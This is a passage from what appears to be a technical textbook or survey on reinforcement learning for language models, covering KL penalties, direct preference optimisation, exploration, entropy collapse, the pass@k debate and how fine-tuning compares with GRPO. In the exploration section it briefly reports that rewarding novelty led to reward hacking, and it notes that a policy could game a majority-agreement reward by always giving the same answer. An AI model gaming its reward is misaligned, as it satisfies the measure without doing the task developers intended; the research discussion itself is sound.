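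Korbak and colleagues were therefore right that maximising reward does not protect variety, but their claim that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty was too strong. Developers also usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum that the formula describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. The equivalence with Bayesian inference holds only with a penalty, so it does not cover the many current RLVR runs that omit one.

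### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula leads to a way of learning from preferences without a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the rearranged version, now written for a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Z(x) term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore put the policy they are training in place of π* and fit it directly to the annotators' choices. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

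−log σ( β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) − β log( π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the score. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one has −3. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which predicts that annotators choose the preferred response 62 per cent of the time. The update then raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the other's, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

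DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or exceeded PPO on summaries and short dialogues. The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO also identifies the optimal policy only if the comparisons cover the relevant responses, and a fixed dataset may contain few of the responses that the policy comes to favour.

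DPO can also lower the probability of the responses that annotators preferred, because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024), the source of the transition rule given earlier, explains why this should often happen. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it must become negative as the policy moves away from that model. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, those responses act as such samples, and their log-ratios fall on average. Some developers add an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred responses to keep their probabilities up.

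### Language models as soft action values

DPO treats the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* extends the argument to tokens using action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s. With a KL penalty, the best policy has the form

π*(a | s) = e^( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ), where V(s) = β log Σ_a e^( Q(s, a)/β )

V is called a soft value because it smoothly approximates the largest action value, approaching it as β goes to 0. Here Q includes the penalty for departing from the reference model.

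This is the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, with the logits as action values and the temperature as β. Given these values, one can solve for a reward that makes them optimal:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(next state)

where V is 0 once the response ends. So for any language model there is some reward function for which its logits are the optimal soft action values. Adding up the rewards along a response makes the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the prompt's soft value plus β times each token's log-ratio.

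In the running example, the prompt's soft value is 0.5 × log 4.19 = 0.717. The optimal policy raises the probability of the first token C from 0.5 to 0.7285, which contributes 0.5 × log(0.7285/0.5) = 0.188. It also raises the chance of a right answer after C from 0.8 to 0.967, which contributes 0.095. The table lists these contributions for all four responses, treating the rest of each response as a second token.

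| Response | Prompt's soft value | First token | Second token | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, right | 0.717 | +0.188 | +0.095 | 1 |
| C, wrong | 0.717 | +0.188 | −0.905 | 0 |
| G, right | 0.717 | −0.305 | +0.588 | 1 |
| G, wrong | 0.717 | −0.305 | −0.412 | 0 |

Each token's term is the change in soft value that the token caused, which is a soft version of the advantage. In the lucky guess, G again gets negative credit and the right answer gets positive credit, though the numbers differ from the ordinary advantages of −0.3 and +0.8.

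The theorem does not show that the implied reward is the one the developers intended. A model that answers "13" to every question is optimal for a reward given for writing "13". The implied reward also depends on the choice of reference model, and if a model is its own reference, it is optimal for a reward of zero. Even with a fixed reference, the model's probabilities do not fully determine the reward. Adding 3 to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the implied reward for the token that led to that state by 3 and raises it by 3 for every possible next token. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

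DPO fits only the sum of the log-ratios over each response, so whether a trained model's individual log-ratios assign useful credit has to be tested empirically. In the paper's main example, a summary of a post about a job interview contained two deliberate errors: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The DPO model's token scores singled out both errors. This is encouraging, but the paper checked credit assignment only by inspecting examples like this one and did not measure how often the scores were right.

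A search experiment gives indirect evidence about the scores. Beam search builds several responses at once and keeps the most probable ones. If the policy is optimal, this amounts to searching for high regularised reward. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 256 test posts, keeping five candidates raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, a sign of over-optimisation. The probabilities therefore carried some information about quality but were not a reliable reward to maximise.

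### Which developers still use the penalty

According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. The 2019 experiments on GPT-2 automatically adjusted the penalty's coefficient, β, by at most 2 per cent per update to keep the divergence near a target. Most developers now use a small fixed β.

Reports on reasoning models and agents differ in how they treat the KL penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none at all could work better in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected GRPO's usual estimate of the divergence, which for a sampled token is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference probability divided by the current one. If the current policy gives a token probability 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.5, q is 50, and the penalty pushes the token's log-probability up with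 a weight of q − 1 = 49. DeepSeek blames such large weights for noisy updates and unstable training. Its correction multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio and includes that ratio in the gradient, which reduces the weight in this example to log q ≈ 3.9 for an on-policy sample.

GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty from their reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". They concentrated on problems that the previous model rarely or never solved, where a strong penalty is most harmful. If the reference model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy solves it only 7 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, but 99.6 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore probably affects the speed of training more than its final result. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, includes a penalty in its GRPO formula but sets the coefficient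 to 0.

Lambert reports in a lecture that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors tested a small penalty. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Their runs became less stable beyond ten turns and had no such problems below five. Lambert concludes that the more urgent danger for these agents is drift from the policy that generated the samples, caused by stale data and software mismatch, and that developers now focus on limiting that drift instead.

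He also says that the penalty matters less with verifiers because they are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) deals with the opposite case, where the reward has no answer key and depends on agreement with the majority of the model's own responses. A policy could earn this reward by giving the same answer every time. The method excludes the answer from the update and keeps a KL penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty for replacing the reasoning with a fixed pattern grows with the length of the response. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains search agents and applies both the penalty and the policy gradient only to the tokens that the model wrote.

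## Exploration: finding responses the model rarely produces

A policy-gradient update can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best, to find out whether they lead to higher reward. A thermostat with two actions can explore by occasionally switching the heater at random, but a language model chooses among about 128,000 tokens at every step, and a token picked at random would nearly always spoil the text.

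### The classical tools

The simplest way to explore is to take some actions at random. An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. With ε = 0.01, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain ten random tokens on average, and only one response in 23,000 would contain none. Most of those tokens would make no sense in context, such as half a foreign word in the middle of an equation.

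A novelty bonus adds reward for states that the agent has rarely visited. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the bonus is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The bonus for the first visit is then ten times the bonus for the hundredth.

Optimism about untried actions works in a similar way. The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the action with the highest value of

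average reward so far + √( 2 log t / n )

where t is the total number of trials and n is the number of times the agent has tried this action. Suppose that after 100 trials action A has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and B has averaged 0.4 over 10. A scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the agent tries B again.

A bonus based on visit counts only helps if states recur. In text they rarely do, so nearly every state would earn the same bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore treated texts that end in the same few tokens as one state. Directly rewarding the number of distinct states led to reward hacking, so they instead penalised repetition and wrong responses shorter than a target length. Average scores rose by 4.4 per cent on tasks like those in training and by 2.7 per cent on others. Szot and colleagues tried a learned novelty bonus for token sequences on a coding task, and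 it did worse than ordinary GRPO.

Most language-model training relies on sampling from the model. Pretraining has concentrated the probability on sensible text, so the samples differ in sensible ways. For example, one solution might start with algebra and another with a diagram. Sampling works well as long as the model might plausibly write a good response.

### Groups without a signal

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability 0.001. A group of 16 samples then contains a correct response with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 0.016, or about once in 63 groups. A single correct response in a group gets an advantage of +3.87. In groups without one, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt under GRPO.

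The table gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong responses.

| Success rate | Group of 16 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 72% |

Larger groups help, but they are an inefficient way to search because most of the extra samples are also wrong. The bottom row shows the same problem for prompts that the model has nearly mastered, although the missing signal matters little there.

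### Entropy collapse

Exploration by sampling depends on the policy staying varied. Entropy measures this variety. For one state, it is

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy often falls to nearly zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy and the test score R in runs that did nothing to prevent the collapse:

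R = −a·e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. Entropy can't fall below 0, where e^H is 1, so the score can't rise above b − a. According to a reader's summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, the experiments covered eleven open models from four families and used no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains.

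The formula gives nearly the same figure. If entropy falls by 73 per cent, from 0.6 to 0.16, the score has risen by 79 per cent of its possible gain, whatever the values of a and b. But the fit describes a particular way of training. It doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains, or that a different method would have the same limit.

Cui and colleagues also explain that entropy falls when tokens that are already probable tend to have high advantages. Raising a token from 90 to 95 per cent lowers the entropy of a two-way choice from 0.33 to 0.20, whereas raising a token from 10 to 20 per cent increases it from 0.33 to 0.50. In their experiments, updates of the first kind predominated for most of training.

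Some of this loss is desirable. In the running example, the best policy always chooses the careful method, so its entropy at the first token is zero. The loss is harmful when it happens before the model has sampled a better method that it rarely uses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

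### Ways to widen the search

A higher sampling temperature increases variety at every position, including those where the model correctly gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose that at every position, at temperature 1, one token has probability 0.999 and 100,000 useless tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The useless tokens' combined share rises to 2.1 per cent at temperature 1.2, or about 21 bad tokens in a 1,000-token response, and to 91 per cent at temperature 2.

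Random variation in an agent's actions may also have no useful effect. Szot and colleagues found that a phone-control agent at high temperature might tap different spots on the same button. Their method has the model write a short strategy at high temperature, then choose its actions at a lower one. Some attempts also begin with a strategy that failed earlier and an instruction to find a different one. In a coding environment, the starting model solved 69 per cent of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing method reached a success rate of 64 per cent, and the strategy method reached 73 per cent.

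An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy H to the objective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage and treats that term as a constant, so the update favours tokens written at uncertain points without directly flattening the distribution. Words that affect the direction of an argument, such as "because" and "however", often appear at these points. But a model can also be uncertain between two synonyms, and exploring that choice is wasteful.

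Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, reports that this method achieves average gains over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Asymmetric clipping raises the upper limit on the importance ratio without changing the lower one. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can reach only about 0.012 in one batch and would need 22 batches at that rate to reach 0.5. With a limit of 1.28, it would need 16. The technique comes from DAPO, but Szot and colleagues dropped it because it hurt results in all their environments.

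Curricula change the prompts rather than the policy. Wachi and colleagues describe two earlier methods, one that picks prompts with success rates near 0.5 and one that keeps those with rates between 0.2 and 0.8. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of 16-response groups with at least one success rises from 1.6 to 56 per cent. A longer token limit can also raise the success rate. Wachi and colleagues found that training worked best when the limit was 1.5 to 2 times the average number of tokens the starting model needed to reach a correct solution.

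Tree search, which Yang and colleagues also list as an exploration method, builds on partial successes. Suppose a solution needs five good decisions in a row, each with probability 0.25. A complete sample succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If the search can identify a good decision as soon as it is sampled, 16 tries at each point will find all five 95 per cent of the time, using only 80 partial samples. If it can check only the final answer, it can't tell which partial solutions to continue.

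### Do models gain abilities or select among them?

If exploration is sampling from the pretrained model, training might only make the model better at choosing among responses it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They gave models the same mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after RLVR, and drew up to 1,024 responses to each problem.

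The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily declined.

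Two invented problems show how both can happen at once:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier problem | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate, harder problem | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k was still lower than the starting model's. Changing the training algorithm made little difference. Six methods, including PPO and GRPO, ended with a pass@1 more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

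Lucky guesses can inflate a model's score when it gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64 per cent of the problems right in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On AIME, the figure was 5 of 6, with one ambiguous case left out. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests. The possibility of lucky guesses therefore casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the overall pattern.

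Replies soon disputed this pattern. *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) argued that much longer training does extend what a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning does so in some cases but not in others. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, pass@1,024 mostly fell, especially in mathematics. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a set of coding contests.

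They also compared solution methods on 240 questions, with 16 responses per model. The trained model used fewer methods per question than the original (2.66 against 3.24), but 12.7 per cent of its responses used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16. Those methods may not be new to the model, because 16 samples will miss a method used in 5 per cent of responses almost half the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen coverage as well as narrow it. For example, raising a success rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 lifts pass@1,024 from 10 per cent to nearly 100.

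### How far selection can go

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew. They created arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers, in which the model had to either apply a list of operations or find an unknown starting number. The model could reason forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each direction suits one kind of problem. They fine-tuned separate models on forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture, using problems of two to five steps, then trained all of them with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

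All three models began with about 80 per cent accuracy on the short problems. On the longer ones, the forward model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward model at about 50 per cent. The mixed model passed 95 per cent because it had learned which strategy to use for which problem. Training also made the model more reliable at carrying out a strategy, provided the problems were harder than those in fine-tuning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge.

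Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for selection at the level of tokens. Given the same text, the trained and original models differed in their most likely next token at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. When they differed, the trained model's top token was usually the original's second most likely. It fell outside the original's top five at no more than 0.12 per cent of positions.

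Akgül and colleagues replaced the original model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This was inevitable because both models always took their most probable token, so the corrected text was the trained model's own response. A response that differs in only a few tokens can still be one the original model rarely produces. One per cent of 1,000 tokens is ten choices, and if the original model gives each a probability of 0.2, it makes all ten about once in ten million attempts.

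Their training experiment is better evidence for selection. It used a few hundred responses from the original model to tens of problems that the model sometimes solved. The method raised the probabilities of tokens in correct responses and lowered those in incorrect ones, but only where the model was uncertain about the next token. After minutes of training on one processor, the models matched or beat RL-trained versions on mathematics tests. In these cases, the method did not need repeated sampling during training, though it still learned from a verifier's scores.

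### Coverage and missing skills

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no single answer because the result depends on the starting model. The relevant theoretical concept is coverage, which Chen and co-authors (2025) define through the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses. They show that coverage affects how well later training and search can work, which pretraining loss alone does not capture. Qu also cites Foster and co-authors (2025), who showed that coverage affects how much computation is needed to explore efficiently.

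One way to measure coverage is to average the ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses y sampled from a desired policy π*, where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose π* keeps only the starting model's right answers, in their original proportions. If those answers had a total probability p under π₀, the ratio is 1/p for each of them. For p = 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, which is also the average number of samples needed from π₀ to find one right answer. If the target were one particular proof with probability 0.000001, the ratio would be a million.

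Coverage in this sense is a matter of degree. A softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible response is technically "already in" the model unless a cut-off such as top-p excludes it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Qu therefore asks whether the model can produce a solution within a realistic number of samples, and separately whether it can carry out each skill the solution needs.

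Training can amplify complete solutions that are common enough to sample. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, it faces a composition problem. According to Qu, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested this case by first teaching a model individual functions while withholding their combination. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. This counts against the claim that training only reweights complete solutions the model already had.

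Qu's own experiments with three small models show the limit of that result. Models that had mastered every component skill could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining skills made successes possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Qu expects that a model lacking the skills themselves will need more supervised training first.

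A more informative reward can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to raise or lower a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a single AIME problem, then trained the model on that problem. They compared a sparse reward, which checked only the answer, with a dense reward, which gave partial credit for five steps of a known solution.

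| Starting model | Success before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table doesn't quite justify Clay and colleagues' conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the starting model. With a 3.9 per cent success rate, the unmodified model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts 99 per cent of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve it. Only the suppressed model tests missing coverage, and it never reached the answer, although its partial credit rose to about 0.6. The dense reward also required knowing the solution in advance, which is rarely possible for problems nobody has solved.

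## Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning compared

Clay and colleagues used fine-tuning to change how often a model solved a problem, then used reinforcement learning to build on what it could already do. Although they used the two methods for different purposes, the update rules are nearly the same.

In reinforcement-learning terms, SFT is behaviour cloning. The learner is trained on a record of the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took, and learns to predict those actions. A thermostat could learn this way from a log of when a caretaker switched the heater on, without receiving any reward based on the temperature. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the example response so far, and the expert's action is the next token of the example.

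### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

For an example response y, SFT changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

This is the policy-gradient rule with a reward of 1 and no baseline. A reward of 1 for every response carries no information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that giving it to all of a model's own responses does not change the policy on average. In the running example, half of the model's samples start with C and push θ by +0.5, and half start with G and push it by −0.5, so the average push is zero. If an expert's examples all start with C, every push is +0.5. SFT therefore learns only from the difference between the examples and what the model would have written itself.

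The importance ratio makes this exact. If π_E is the distribution of the examples, and the model gives each of them some probability, then

average over examples of ∇ log π(y) = average over the model's own responses of ( π_E(y) / π(y) ) · ∇ log π(y)

On average, SFT is a policy gradient on the model's own responses, where the reward is π_E(y)/π(y), the probability of response y among the examples divided by its probability under the model. A response that makes up 10 per cent of the examples but only 0.1 per cent of the model's output therefore has a reward of 100. With a verifier, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 no matter how rarely the model produces it.

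*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that the loss functions of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in who produced the samples and in whether training lowers the probability of bad samples. They can also differ in how much weight each sample gets. The table compares five methods on these three points. Filtered fine-tuning applies the fine-tuning update to the model's own responses after a verifier has checked them.

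| Method | Who writes the samples | Do bad samples lower probabilities? | Weight of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | No | Equal |
| Filtered fine-tuning, right answers only | The current model | No | Equal |
| Filtered fine-tuning, right and wrong answers | The current model | Yes | Equal size, opposite sign |
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Depends on the group's success rate |
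| DPO | Usually other models | Yes | Larger if the model ranks the pair wrongly |

Cloning has a well-known weakness called exposure bias, which *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) describes for SFT. In training, the model only continues text taken from the examples, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying from what the examples cover, 63 per cent of 1,000-token responses will stray at least once, and the rest of each of those responses continues from unfamiliar text. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover explains the value of reinforcement learning for language models, because a model cannot delete a token. But a reasoning model can recover by writing that a step was wrong and redoing it.

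### The case that GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples. The standard set-up assumes that the state is only a list of earlier actions and that every token gets an equal share of the credit for the final reward. The paper concludes from these assumptions that the task is really a contextual bandit, much as *Back to Basics* did.

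Their derivation starts from GRPO's objective. They drop the KL penalty and assume that every importance ratio stays within the clipping limits. All tokens in a response have the same advantage, so it can move outside the sum over tokens. With pass-or-fail rewards, all right responses to a prompt have the same positive advantage A⁺ and all wrong ones the same negative advantage A⁻. For G responses with lengths Lᵢ, the gradient becomes

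(1/G) · [ Σ_right (A⁺/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + Σ_wrong (A⁻/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

The sum over correct responses raises their log-probabilities, as fine-tuning would, and the sum over wrong responses lowers theirs. Samineni and colleagues replace A⁺ and A⁻ with fixed weights of +0.5 and −0.5. They keep GRPO's importance ratios and clipping, and discard groups in which all five responses are correct or all five are wrong.

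They tested it on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 22.7 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| GRPO | 92.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 37.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | – | 76.9 | 70.8 | 42.4 |
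| PPO | 91.8 | – | – | – |
| Filtered, right and wrong | 91.5 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 37.9 |
| Filtered, right only | – | 75.0 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Filtered, wrong only | – | 76.0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods scored about the same on GSM8K, even PPO, which uses a critic and so breaks the assumption of equal credit. Training on wrong answers alone did nearly as well. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07 per cent on these school problems before training and 82 to 84 per cent afterwards. It could surely solve more than one in a thousand before training, so the checker was probably rejecting the format of its answers.

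On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did 5.5 points worse with filtered fine-tuning than with GRPO. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test problems. The difference may come from how the two methods weight responses. If one of five responses is right, GRPO gives it a weight of +2 and each wrong one −0.5, so the weights sum to zero. Filtered fine-tuning gives the wrong responses the same weights but the right one only +0.5. When successes are rare, as they were at the start of Countdown, it therefore mostly lowers the probabilities of wrong responses. However, the 0.5-billion-parameter model did equally well with both methods, which is evidence against this explanation.

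Methods that score similarly on the training task can also differ on other tasks. Before training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40.8 per cent on the harder MATH-500 problems. Training on GSM8K with GRPO lowered this score to 34.0 per cent, whereas filtered fine-tuning on right and wrong answers raised it to 49.4 per cent.

The derivation is sound under its assumptions, but the equivalence it shows can be read in either direction. Rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5 give weights of +0.5 and −0.5, as in the last column of the policy-gradient table for the running example. Apart from the division by length and the discarded groups, filtered fine-tuning on right and wrong answers is the plain policy gradient. It samples from the current policy, lowers the probability of failures and corrects for stale samples with importance ratios, none of which ordinary SFT does. One could equally say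 that Samineni and colleagues simplified a reinforcement learning algorithm and found that it still worked. Their experiments show that GRPO's particular weights matter little on easy tasks. Whether such training can produce new abilities depends on what the model can sample, whatever the method is called.

### Why responses get longer

DeepSeek attributed the growing length of R1's responses during training to the model learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues instead propose that the growth comes from GRPO dividing each response's update by its length. An advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages short wrong responses more strongly per token than long ones, and for the same reason it favours short right responses over long ones.

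Their measurements on Countdown fit this account. With GRPO, wrong responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model first got shorter and then much longer, while right responses grew only slightly. Filtered fine-tuning showed the same pattern when it used both right and wrong answers, but lengths stayed roughly constant when it used only right ones.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the preference for length to equal credit combined with division by length. Dr. GRPO (2025), a revision of GRPO, helps to separate the two. They describe it as removing the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, while still giving every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the first token commits the model to 100 or 1,000 tokens with equal probability, and both responses are wrong with an advantage of −1. Under GRPO, the first token has a weight of −0.01 in the short response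 and −0.001 in the long one, so the average update makes the long response more likely. Under Dr. GRPO, both weights are −1 and the two updates cancel, so the preference for length comes from the division rather than from equal credit on its own.

Dividing by response length has a limited effect in GRPO because the advantages within each group add up to zero. If right and wrong responses have the same range of lengths, the push towards shorter right answers exactly offsets the push towards longer wrong ones. The bias remains only once the text already shows that the answer is going wrong, and from there the model learns to keep writing instead of finishing. This explains long wrong answers better than it explains a general increase in length.

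Samineni and colleagues also found no evidence that longer responses improved reasoning, but they capped responses at 1,024 tokens and measured length on arithmetic puzzles. In the competition mathematics described earlier, Delethink's accuracy kept improving with far longer reasoning. Some growth in length can therefore be useful, even if dividing by length also causes growth that doesn't help.

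### What on-policy samples add

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether on-policy samples protect a model's older abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, trying dozens of settings for each. GRPO received a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their older abilities, while the SFT models lost some of theirs, most sharply after training on mathematics.

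Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts. This divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96 per cent for a small network that classified images of digits. The 96 per cent figure is the one quoted earlier from Lambert.

A comparison of four methods on the science questions separated the effects of the two differences between the loss functions, on-policy sampling and learning from wrong answers. GRPO and a version of it trained only on right answers both use on-policy samples, and both caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from wrong answers, both use fixed data, and both caused more forgetting. This suggests that on-policy sampling reduces forgetting, and it contradicts an earlier account by Lai and colleagues that credited the wrong answers.

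The running example shows why the source of the samples matters. Three policies below always answer correctly, but they lie at different distances from the starting model:

| Policy | Share starting with C | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own right answers, in their original proportions | 80% | 0.69 |
| Copies of an expert who always uses the careful method | 100% | 0.92 |
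| Copies of an expert who always guesses and is right | 0% | 2.30 |

Of all policies that are always right, the one that keeps only the model's own right answers, in their original proportions, has the smallest divergence from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient converges to this policy under certain conditions, but ordinary training may not meet them. In the earlier example with a separate logit for each response, the policy gradient favoured the careful answer beyond its original proportion. The theorem also concerns the divergence of the new policy from the old one, whereas forgetting followed the divergence of the old policy from the new one slightly more closely.

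If this explanation is right, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its training data keeps the model close to its starting point. In the digit experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning also preserved older abilities as well as that model had. On-policy sampling is a convenient way to find solutions close to the starting model, but a developer with the right dataset doesn't need it. The researchers did not test frontier-sized models or methods that keep sampling during training but learn from off-policy data.

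Swamy and colleagues asked the same question about performance on the new task. The advantage is harder to explain there because people supply a fixed set of comparisons in RLHF. The reward model can only lose information from that set, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. They proved that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and training is perfect.

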